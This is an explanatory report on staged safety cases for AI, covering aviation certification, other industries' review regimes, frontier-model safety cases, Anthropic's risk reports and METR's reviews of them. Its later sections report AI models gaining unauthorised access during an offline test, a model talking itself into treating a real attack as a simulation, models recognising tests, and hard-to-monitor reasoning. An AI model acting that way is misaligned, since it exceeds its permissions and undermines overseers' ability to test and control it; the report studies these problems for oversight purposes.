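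The component's domain can be wider than the system's. Suppose an aircraft uses a camera-based landing aid only in daylight. Its developers might include dusk in the model's domain and train on dusk images to improve the model's performance near the limit of daylight. A reviewer who confused the two domains could wrongly conclude that the system was approved for use at dusk.

The W also ends before the aircraft enters service. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a loop that returns operating data to the developers. It leaves open how much data the loop needs, how to transfer it securely and what to do if an updated model requires new hardware, since airlines cannot replace hardware as easily as software.

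### The European proposals of 2025 and 2026

No part of this process is yet a settled route to approval for AI in aircraft. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace reports that the notice covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them, with guidance on assurance, human factors and ethics. The consultation lasted three months.

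On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper, which sets out the agency's technical objectives. The previous issue, from 2024, covered only machine learning. The new one adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge (EASA, 2026). It also covers advanced automation, in which the human user may be elsewhere or absent. The consultation closed on 12 August, and EASA still described the document as a proposal in a paper it presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that September.

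In the meantime, EASA can apply its objectives to individual projects. EASA explains in Issue 02 that it may refer to the guidance in a certification review item, which records how a project has to show compliance. Companies can therefore begin before the rules exist, but they may face different requirements from one another. An industry standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, should reduce these differences. Werner and colleagues expected it to be first published in 2026.

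The amount of evidence is supposed to depend on the risk. EASA gives the example of AI tools that companies use in their own work. A tool may need no approval of its own if people fully and independently check its output, but it does need approval if a safety-related task relies on the output without such a check. By this reasoning, a team that used AI to label its training images could either have people check every label or produce evidence that the labelling tool is reliable.

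### The objection that nobody can verify some objectives

Critics accept the general shape of the W but doubt some of its objectives. Christensen and colleagues report the objection that developers can verify some of them only by experiment and others not at all. One source of this criticism is *On the Feasibility of EASA Learning Assurance Objectives for Machine Learning Components* (2024), which describes an attempt to meet the objectives with a fairly simple network that approximates a standard model of the Earth's magnetic field. The attempt ran into ambiguous definitions, prohibitive computing requirements and very limited theoretical guarantees. A camera system will cause more trouble because its task is more complex.

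The clearest example is objective LM-04 in Issue 02, which calls for a generalisation bound, a guaranteed limit on how much worse a model could perform on new inputs than on its training data. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that EASA acknowledges such bounds are usually too loose for large networks.

A simple bound shows why. Suppose that training could produce any of N different models, and that the team has n independent examples. Then, with 95% confidence:

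true error ≤ training error + √((ln N + ln 20) / 2n)

A network with seven million weights of 8 bits each has 56 million bits, so N is 2 to the power of 56 million and ln N is about 39 million. With a million training images, the formula allows the true error to exceed the training error by 440 percentage points. Error rates cannot exceed 100%, so this guarantees nothing. To reduce the allowed gap to one percentage point, the team would need about 194 billion images. More refined bounds are tighter, but still not tight enough for large networks.

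The calculation is much easier after training. Testers have one model and images that played no part in choosing it, so N is 1. With 6,000 independent images, the gap shrinks to 1.6 percentage points. If the model makes no errors on them, the earlier 3/p rule gives a tighter limit of 0.05%.

As Christensen and colleagues explain, proposed Issue 03 similarly divides LM-04 into two objectives. The a priori objective still depends on theory, while developers can meet the a posteriori one by checking the trained model. A reviewer can therefore accept good test evidence for the second objective without treating the first as met, although the theoretical problem remains unsolved. The test result still applies only to conditions like those in the test.

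### Checking every possible input

A more ambitious answer is to test the model on every input it can receive. This is possible for some aircraft collision-avoidance systems, which look up the right advice to the pilot in a table. The table would need at least 4 gibibytes of memory, whereas a recent flight computer may have 512 megabytes. A neural network can approximate the table in far less memory, but it gets some entries wrong.

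Christensen and colleagues correct those errors with a "safety net". They run the network on every entry in the table and store the ones it gets wrong in a small list. In flight, the system checks the list first and uses the network only if the situation is not on it. The researchers built two versions from simplified public systems:

| System | Entries in the original table | Share the network gets right | Total memory |
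|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal avoidance (turn left or right) | About 2.2 million | 99.65% | 4.8 MiB |
| Vertical avoidance (climb or descend) | About 36 million | 97.77% | 223 MiB |

The combined system matches every entry in the table. A poor network would only make the list longer, so the safety argument does not depend on how well the training went. For this kind of task, the method fully resolves the objection.

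The engineers need a table with the right answer for every input, which few tasks have. Nobody has one for photographs of roads, for example. The table may also be wrong, and the network would then reproduce its mistakes exactly. Aircraft also meet situations that fall between the points in the table. The system treats each one as the nearest point, and the guarantee does not show that the resulting advice is right. The full versions of these systems also have larger tables, with about 30 times as many entries for the vertical system and more than 20,000 times as many for the horizontal one.

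A regulator could also ask for a few broad properties instead of a long list of objectives. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes an FAA attempt to do this, which started in 2016. A company would have to show that it had defined the right behaviour, that the product behaved that way in foreseeable conditions, and that anything extra in the product was harmless. According to the white paper, these properties are too abstract to use without further detail. Once engineers add the detail for a neural network, they have to decide again what counts as proof.

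For most systems, the practical answer is to limit what the model can do. A conventional monitor can block its dangerous outputs, or the company can use the model only where a failure would have minor effects. If an objective cannot be met, the reviewer should record it as unmet and restrict the system's use accordingly, rather than accept a report that has the right title but does not show that the objective was met.

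### The four reviews applied to data and training

The table below is an illustration, and no regulator has adopted it. It applies the four software reviews to the stop-sign detector.

| Review | When | Fixed evidence | What the reviewer looks at | A reason to send work back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Before the team collects images | Requirements, operating domain, data requirements and the plan for keeping verification data from the developers | Everything, because the documents are short | The data requirements leave out British give-way signs |
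| Development, first part | With half of the images collected | Images, labels, labelling instructions and data log | 300 random labels and every image of a damaged sign in fog | Labellers have boxed only the visible part of hidden signs |
| Development, second part | After the developers have selected a model | Full training data, code, settings, weights and development log | The reasons for the choice, and test results for each condition | Pictures of the same sign appear in the training and test data |
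| Verification, first part | Before the testers open the verification data | Test plan, with the sample size and the number of misses allowed | The whole plan | The plan counts video frames as independent samples |
| Verification, second part | After the tests | All results and the record of who had access to the data | Every missed sign and a sample of the successes | The testers extended the test after a miss |
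| Final | After installation in the car | The compressed model, its hash, results from the car's computer and the list of open problems | Differences between the tested and installed versions | The hash of the installed model does not match |

The FAA's rule of waiting until half the work is complete suits data collection. Reviewers will see any bad labelling habit in the first half of the images, and the team can correct it before labelling the rest. The rule does not suit training, because reviewers can learn little about the final network from a half-trained one. It is harmful in verification, because testers who look at half of the results may be tempted to change the plan, and the developers may learn which signs the model missed. The illustration therefore divides the second and third reviews in two.

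Six formal visits of three months each would add up to a year and a half if the team stopped work for every one, but it can keep working during most of them. The team does have to wait for the review of the test plan, because the verification data is no longer unseen once the team has used it. For a small update, the reviewer could check the change analysis and the new test results without a visit.

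### Health, nuclear and defence

Other industries divide the power to stop a project differently. British health software has a pair of standards, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the hospital or other organisation that uses the product. Each organisation writes its own safety case and needs a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management. NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes, which write up consultations, relies on both standards.

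Nuclear operators in Britain need a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The licence conditions allow ONR to require an operator to get ONR's consent before moving from one stage of construction, commissioning or modification to the next. In 2024, ONR and its American and Canadian counterparts published a joint paper on AI in nuclear applications. The paper sets out principles but does not create a new route to approval.

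In British defence, contractors usually write safety cases under Defence Standard 00-056. Military aircraft have an additional regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, which the government set up after Haddon-Cave's review. The Ministry of Defence issued its directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in 2024.

| Field | Timing | Reviewer | Who can say no | AI guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health software | Before release by the manufacturer, before use by the hospital, and after significant changes | A clinical safety officer in each organisation | Senior management of each organisation | NHS England's guidance on scribes |
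| Nuclear | At hold points during the work, with a broad review of the plant about every ten years | The operator's own independent assessors, then ONR | ONR | The joint paper by three regulators |
| Defence | During the project and before entry into service | Often an independent safety auditor, and for aircraft the Military Aviation Authority | The officer accountable for the risk to life, and for aircraft also the regulator | JSP 936 |

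The nuclear system has the strongest veto, because the operator cannot lawfully pass a hold point without ONR's consent. Such a veto suits a few large plants that take years to build, but a regulator would need a huge staff to approve every update to hospital software in the same way.

The health standards are quicker and place the second review where many hazards arise. In the prostate-cancer study, for example, the hospital was better placed than the manufacturer to find the risk of attaching results to the wrong patient. The weakness is that the safety officer works for the organisation that wants to sell or use the product. Neither standard requires a national regulator to approve the safety case, although separate rules can add an outside review if the software is also a medical device.

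### Early contact and independence

EASA recommends early, non-binding technical discussions to avoid surprises late in the approval process. It suggests that authorities first ask what the system is for, what its limits are, what role people play, where the data come from and how the company will monitor it. The FAA also wanted its reviews to begin early, because a bad planning decision can make the objectives impossible to meet later. Early contact is especially valuable for machine learning, because fixing a missing requirement may mean collecting new data.

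Reviewers who work closely with a developer can lose their independence. An official who has spent two years helping a company write its data requirements will find it hard to reject them, and the company may claim, sometimes fairly, that it only did what the regulator wanted. The risk is greater when the regulator delegates review work to the developer's own engineers, who know the software better than any outsider could but may depend on the developer for their careers.

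*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which discusses AI assurance in general, argues that a third party with no conflict of interest with the AI industry must carry out the evaluation, because developers cannot earn trust by vouching for themselves. This rule is sensible for the final judgement but may be impractical for the detailed checks, since many of the people who understand a new kind of model work for the companies that build it.

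A regulator can keep most of the benefit of early contact by assigning advice and final review to different officials. One official answers the developer's questions in writing and explains what kind of evidence would be acceptable, without designing the solution. Another official, who took no part in those discussions, leads the final review and can see the whole correspondence. The regulator can still use the developer's specialists for routine checks, as long as it repeats a random sample of those checks and examines the evidence for the worst hazards itself. If the developer pays for an outside assessor, it should need the regulator's approval to appoint or dismiss them. Otherwise the developer could replace an assessor who raised too many findings.

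## Safety cases for general-purpose AI models

Before training the stop-sign detector, engineers wrote down what it had to do, so a reviewer could compare the finished model with those requirements. Developers of general-purpose models first train a model on a vast range of text, images and code, then test it to find out what it can do. Its uses can range from writing a wedding speech to finding flaws in a bank's software.

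A safety case argues that a system is safe for a stated use, which is difficult for a general-purpose model because its users decide what to use it for. In the first two stages of AMLAS, engineers also set safety requirements in advance, but they cannot do this if nobody yet knows which dangerous abilities the model will have. They therefore start from a few kinds of severe harm, such as cyberattacks or the spread of biological weapons, and ask whether the model could contribute to them.

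### Three reasons a model might be safe enough

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketched what a safety case could look like for "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Besides the usual claims, arguments and evidence, it has a scope, which covers who can use the model, through what kind of access and with which safeguards. The central argument can take three forms:

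- The model is not able to cause serious harm, even if somebody tries to use it that way. The evidence comes mainly from tests of dangerous abilities, with limits that the developer sets after consulting experts.
- The model has the ability, but safeguards such as filters, restricted access and monitoring prevent the harm.
- The model has the ability but will not use it to cause catastrophic harm.

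Most developers began with the first argument, because their safety policies already relied on it. These policies, known as safety frameworks, apply to all of a company's models and list the abilities that would call for stronger safeguards. A safety case covers one model, but it also has to justify the framework, because showing that a developer followed its own policy does not show that the policy is strict enough.

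In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people reaches one in ten million a year. By the 3/p rule, showing from experience alone that the risk is below this threshold would take 30 million years without such an event. Tests of the model show which tasks it can do, not how likely such an event is, so somebody has to judge how much a model that fails those tasks could still add to the risk of a catastrophe. A reviewer should probably start with that judgement, since the rest of the argument depends on it. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sufficient.

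### Four decisions about one model

Buhl and colleagues mostly discuss the decision to deploy a model, but a developer could also use a safety case to decide whether to start training. Putting the decisions in order gives something like this:

| Decision | What the developer knows | What it has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The planned data and computing power, and how earlier models turned out | Security and safeguards will be ready for the abilities the model might have |
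| Before internal use | Results of the first tests | The model cannot do serious damage with the access that staff give it |
| Before release | Fuller tests, a record of internal use and perhaps reports from outside testers | The safeguards work against members of the public who try to defeat them |
| After release | Usage records, incidents and new ways of using the model | The assumptions still hold, or the company can restrict the model in time |

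Internal use is easy to overlook because the public never sees it, and a regulator that looked only at releases would miss it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers an unreleased model, Model 2, that the company planned to use only internally. Anthropic also considers catastrophic harm from misaligned models more likely to come from internal use, where a model may work on the company's own code and research, than from outside use.

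A developer that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter or withdraw the model after release. If the developer releases the weights, it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so the safety case for an open-weight model has to cover, at release, everything that users might later do to it, including removing its safeguards.

### Comparing a new model with its predecessor

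A developer's previous model is an obvious reference system. The same company trained it, often by similar methods, and has records of how people used it. The comparison is most useful for what stays the same, such as security procedures or how staff monitor the model, and least useful for the model's abilities, since developers usually build a new model to improve them.

The European Union has a rule for such comparisons in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code's safety chapter, in the version of July 2025, lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer makes the comparison separately for each serious risk. The reference model has to meet three conditions:

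- It has normally been through a full risk assessment, with an acceptable result that the developer has reported to the EU's AI Office.
- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards.
- There is no other good reason to doubt that its risk is acceptable.

The new model then has to meet three more:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
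- It scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin.
- There is no known difference in its design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

The main saving is that the developer no longer needs independent evaluators to test the new model for that risk, though it still has to identify the risks and run the benchmarks. Unlike the European rail regulation, the Code requires developers to consider differences in technology. The exemption should work well for a smaller or cheaper version of an assessed model, but will seldom cover a new flagship.

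Model 2 shows why the developer has to consider several benchmarks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz compares it with the earlier Mythos 5. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. A developer that looked only at the index might conclude that little had changed, but on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

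Even a suitable benchmark has a margin of error. If two models each answer 80% of 500 questions correctly, and the results are independent, the difference between their scores is uncertain by about five percentage points either way. A developer could therefore dismiss a gain of two points as noise. After five such gains in successive releases, however, the score would have risen from 80% to 90%, halving the number of errors. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline, here the last fully assessed model, would reveal the cumulative gain.

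Another problem is that a benchmark can become too easy, which makes the comparison easy to pass but uninformative. If both models score 99%, the new one meets the condition on scores, but it may be able to do much harder tasks that the benchmark does not contain.

Developers sometimes compare a model with its competitors. Mowshowitz notes that the August report considers both the absolute risk from Anthropic's models and the extra risk they add, given that other companies have models too. The extra risk matters for deciding what one company should do, but it is little help in judging whether the total risk is acceptable, because ten companies could each add a small risk and justify it by citing the other nine.

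### Anthropic's first reports

Anthropic's risk reports are the most useful public example of how a developer's safety argument changes from one model to the next. They contain explicit claims, evidence and external reviews, but they are not complete safety cases in the engineering sense.

Anthropic's pilot report (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage by the company's models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, using evidence available up to 20 August 2025. An internal stress-testing team and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the text that Anthropic removed from the public version. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company considered the risk "very low but not negligible" and applied this conclusion to future models within a specified scope. Defining that scope in advance is sensible, because otherwise a company can decide after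 each release that the old conclusion still applies.

In February 2026, Anthropic published a broader report and expected to issue a new one every three to six months. One section argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Opus 4.6 did so well on the available tests that they could not rule out this ability, so much of the argument relied on a survey of 16 employees.

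METR (2026) reviewed this section in May and accepted its conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. The reviewers criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". The size matters because even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 employees at random and all of them had answered "no", as many as 17% of the staff could have disagreed, at 95% confidence.

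METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. That evidence could not have informed the decision to release the model. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it. By August, the main question was whether AI could do this.

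### What the August report reopened

Anthropic's second report in the series, published on 14 August 2026, covered the period to 15 July. It had 186 pages. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading for security specialists, lists the changes in the ratings, which the table combines with METR's description of the February report:

| Risk | February | August | Main reason |
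|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low | Low | Greater uncertainty about what the models might do |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Lower than in August | Raised, but no higher than low | Anthropic discovered that some filters had been off |
| Automated research and development | Very low, according to METR | Low, with less conviction | The best task-based tests had become too easy |

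The accounts differ on the last row, because ai.rud.is describes the rating as unchanged at "low".

Anthropic had to correct its February conclusion about weapons because of a mistake in its own operations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap in filtering lasted eleven months. The filters may have worked perfectly wherever they were on, but the February argument had assumed they were on everywhere that mattered.

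The misalignment section has the most detailed argument. Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model's internal reasoning pursues something a fully informed, reasonable person would object to. Anthropic divides it into three groups: misalignment that the company knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in some. For each group, the risk is

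probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The total risk is the sum of the three products. This is correct by definition, but it is easy to choose the wrong numbers. Suppose there is a 1% chance of widespread hidden misalignment and the safeguards normally prevent 90% of the harm, so the product is 0.1% of the full harm. But misalignment that is still hidden has already escaped the company's checks, so the safeguards may work less well against it. If they prevented only 20% of the harm, the product would be 0.8%, eight times as much. Mowshowitz makes the same objection without the numbers. Anthropic claims only that such harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

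Anthropic argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that widespread hidden misalignment is unlikely in the new ones. This is a reference-system argument, and the report's list of limitations includes the main objection to it, which is that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as developers make it larger. Anthropic therefore supports the claim with other evidence, such as its training methods and direct tests of the new models. Together, its claims implied a very low risk, but Anthropic rated the risk "low" because of the uncertainty.

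The value of experience with earlier models also depends on the quality of the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January 2026, during a test that was supposed to have no internet connection. The company discovered this only in August, while assembling records for METR, so the incident could not have informed the February report.

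Anthropic also reworded two of the thresholds in its safety policy, on automated research and on novel biological weapons. Mowshowitz worries that the new wording on weapons focuses too narrowly on whether a model can replace scarce human experts. A developer may have good reasons to change a threshold, but if the model has changed too, readers cannot tell what a new rating means unless the developer also applies the old threshold to the new model.

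### How fast AI was speeding up research

Between August and October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. On 5 November it published its findings and a review of the August report's section on automated research. In the review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

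The public report was more definite about the acceleration than the private version that METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of the two. Anthropic told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

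The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the public statement hid the uncertainty. An estimate just below a limit does not show that the true figure is below it, as in the earlier example of a detector that misses exactly one sign in 2,000 during a test. Anthropic would have needed an upper estimate below 2 to support the claim "not yet by a factor of 2".

METR's own figures varied widely. Most of its team judged that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the factor was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Open-ended research is harder to measure, and Anthropic's progress there may have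 been slower.

Some observers drew a firmer conclusion, including METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

METR's reviews in May and November both accepted the rating but found fault with how Anthropic supported or presented it. This suggests that the company's overall judgement was reasonable, but that outsiders should not rely on the public argument alone. An early warning threshold is useful only if the company recognises in time that it may have crossed it.

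### When a model becomes too capable

An argument that a model lacks some ability applies to one version of the model, used in certain ways. Better tools, better prompts or further training can make the same model more capable, and the next model will probably be more capable still. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that the February report did not cover the much stronger Mythos Preview. That model already existed when METR published its review.

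Buhl and colleagues build a margin into the safety case to deal with this. Their sketch allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools, and for some further training. Once developers have used up the margin, they have to write a new case. If that improvement came twice as fast as expected, the margin would last only six months. METR published its review of the August report almost three months after the report appeared, and a review that long would take up nearly half of those six months.

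Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. When a model passes almost every task in a test, the developer can no longer use the result to show that the model lacks the ability being tested. The developer then needs either harder tasks, which take longer to write and grade, or a different argument.

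A refusal during a test is also ambiguous, because the model might be able to do the task. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted refusals as successes for its model GPT-6 Astra. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 20 and refuses 50. Its score is 30% if refusals count as failures and 80% if they count as successes. Counting them as successes may overstate the model's ability, but it is the safer choice for an argument that the model cannot do something.

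Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to show that safeguards prevent its use, which requires different evidence. Testers have to try to defeat the safeguards, and the company has to show that they cover every route to the model and that staff would quickly notice a failure. Coverage can matter more than filter quality. Suppose a filter checks 95% of dangerous requests and stops 99% of those it checks. About 6% of all dangerous requests get through, most of them unchecked. Improving the filter to 99.9% would reduce this only to about 5%. The engineers should extend the coverage first and then monitor it continuously, as in a dynamic safety case.

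It is harder to argue that the model will not misuse its abilities. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become more difficult to monitor reliably. The company released the model anyway and treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. The evidence for alignment comes largely from a model's behaviour in tests, and one limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

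A model can also mistake a real situation for a simulation. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, quotes the company's account of an incident in which Mythos 5 recognised that an action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. A model's good behaviour in situations it knows are real would not have prevented this. For now, developers should treat evidence of good intentions as a supplement to safeguards, and design those safeguards to work even if the model is misaligned.

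### The law in late 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but a developer that follows it is presumed to comply with the main obligations. Martino Lena objects that the Code leaves too much to the developers. For example, they have to justify their criteria for acceptable risk but can largely decide what counts as an adequate justification. She proposes a public list of the points at which developers make such judgements, so that the AI Office can compare companies.

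California relies more on disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose evidence about it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes how government bodies can check the companies' claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. It aims partly to collect evidence for future rules, because rules that come too early may entrench ineffective practices. The law's value therefore depends on whether the state can examine the evidence properly. The report recommends strengthening the organisations that evaluate models and ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

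The United Kingdom has a respected testing body, the AI Security Institute, but no law on frontier AI safety. *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps. Two are the lack of safety evidence before release and the lack of independent verification of developers' claims. Others concern internal use, mandatory incident reports and the power to stop a deployment. The committee points out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute can examine a model before release, or that anyone will act if the institute disagrees with the company.

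Martino Lena reports that Anthropic did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, but that a few days later its chief executive committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. The committee recommends targeted legislation, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, but the government has not yet decided how to respond.

The US federal government has sometimes intervened before a model's release. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, to allow time to assess its abilities. Such a request can be made quickly, but developers cannot plan for it as they could for a review with published entry conditions.

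### Flexibility and outside checks

Developers want freedom in how they demonstrate safety for the same reasons that led Britain's regulators to adopt safety cases. Buhl and colleagues add that fixed rules give companies little reason to do better than the rules require. If Europe had written capability tests into law in 2024, developers might still have to run them after every model could pass them.

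Companies also want to keep some evidence confidential. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a safety concern as well as a commercial one, because publishing methods that accelerate AI research could increase the risk.

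Critics reply that a company with so much discretion is judging its own safety work. Casar points out in the letter that Anthropic began reviewing its test records only two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and doubts that Anthropic's own systems would ever have found the incidents. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry on 13 October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind responded immediately afterwards in the same session.

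Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases can be long, technical and partly secret, and that reviewing them takes judgement. A regulator might therefore approve a weak case or come to depend on the industry's view of what is safe. Safety cases are also harder for the public to check than clear rules.

The case for flexibility is strong for test methods, since a developer may know best how to test its new model. It is much weaker for access, because that knowledge is no reason to let the developer decide what an outside reviewer can see. The terms of METR's reviews varied widely. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the October review, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. For the November assessment, METR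 saw extensive internal data and interviewed staff, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests and METR did not try the unreleased models itself.

A law could give a reviewer the right to see confidential evidence, with penalties for leaking it, and let the reviewer publish its verdict on each claim without the company's consent. The public would still have to trust the reviewer, but could at least see which conclusions rest on secret evidence. METR did part of this in November by publishing a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

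## Evidence on whether staged safety cases work

People can mean different things when they say that safety cases work. There is reasonable evidence that teams manage to follow the method, patchy evidence that reviewers find faults, and weak evidence that fewer people get hurt. METR's reviewers found several faults in Anthropic's arguments, which is one sign that outside review is useful.

### Whether teams can follow the method

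Outside teams have completed the AMLAS process, as the SMIRK case showed. Paterson and colleagues report that it has also supported policy and industry guidance for the defence, health care and car sectors. This shows that people find the method usable, but not that it makes their systems safer.

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins set a stricter test by distinguishing a case study in its natural industrial setting from one that only illustrates a method. An illustration helps to explain the method but is not evidence that it will work elsewhere. Much of the evidence for AMLAS, which Habli and Hawkins helped to develop, does not meet this test. The stop-sign detector is an illustration, SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and the sepsis researchers used old hospital records. The prostate-cancer study did take place in a working hospital, but it covered deployment and not the earlier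 stages.

A company deciding whether to adopt AMLAS would also want to know how many hours it takes and whether two teams assessing the same component would reach the same verdict.

### The Carnegie Mellon trials

Kim and colleagues tried their grading scheme for outside assessors on two real systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. A private firm had built a tool to tag business documents so staff could process them more efficiently. A public agency was testing a tool to help allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed four people about the first tool and seven about the second, for one to two hours each. They used the first trial to draft the grades and fill gaps in the interview questions, so only the second tested the revised version.

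They also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance, who worked for financial companies, a car manufacturer and a non-profit. The experts judged the scheme after a ten-minute presentation and did not use it themselves.

The trials revealed problems that a test of the model's accuracy would have missed. The firm built the document tool largely to show that it was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the project was technically feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users. They responded badly to the tool in testing, and the firm never put it into service. At the housing agency, one user wanted to know how the model affected later decisions and outcomes but had no way to find out.

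Staff turnover had also left gaps in what people knew. Three successive teams had worked on the housing model, and a leader on the document tool had joined only after the modelling ran into difficulty. One housing employee felt "a little messy" trying to remember decisions made long before.

Kim and colleagues conclude that an organisation with little money for assurance may get the most from spending it at the start of a project. This is sensible because a team can drop an unwanted product cheaply before building it, and the people who chose it are still there to explain why. But both trials looked back at existing systems, so neither tested an early review. Managers determined to have an AI project might have ignored a warning from one.

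The trials had other limits. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they could not properly test the half of the scheme that grades outcomes. They interviewed nobody who needed housing, and one employee doubted that such people would understand the questions. They applied the scheme themselves and did not measure how many problems it missed or whether another kind of review would have found more. They call their evidence exploratory and say that a true test of effectiveness would need a randomised study over several years.

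The experts also disagreed about how well the scheme would work. One thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI, and another found it too high-level. A third could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to outside assurance, partly because internal teams know the business and the system better.

### What reviewers find and what they miss

Britain's offshore oil and gas industry provides much better evidence that reviews find faults. After the Piper Alpha disaster, the law required operators to get a safety case accepted for every installation. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) covers the first two years. By the end of March 1995, the regulator's assessors had raised 588 issues that would or might prevent acceptance, and operators had resolved 545 of them. In a limited sample,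 almost 45% of issues concerned engineering, 40% concerned hazard analysis and risk assessment, and the rest concerned management systems.

Some of the issues led to physical changes. The operator of a floating platform replaced six mooring lines after assessors questioned what would happen if the mooring system failed. The owner of a drilling rig agreed to add heat protection along the route to the lifeboats. Another owner could not show that the risks on its rig were tolerable, so it withdrew the safety case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain.

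The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) thinks the indirect effect may be as large as the direct one, because operators who expect a thorough review have a reason to look for problems beforehand. HSE was judging its own work, but new mooring lines are a physical change rather than paperwork.

The number of faults that reviewers find does not show how many they miss, but a method ecologists use to count animals can give an estimate. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults and another, working separately, finds 15, including ten that the first also found. The second reviewer found half of the first one's faults, so probably found about half of all the faults, which gives a total of about 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain. The estimate is too low if some faults are hard for everyone to see. Both reviewers could easily miss an assumption that no document states, like the one behind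 the Ariane 5 failure.

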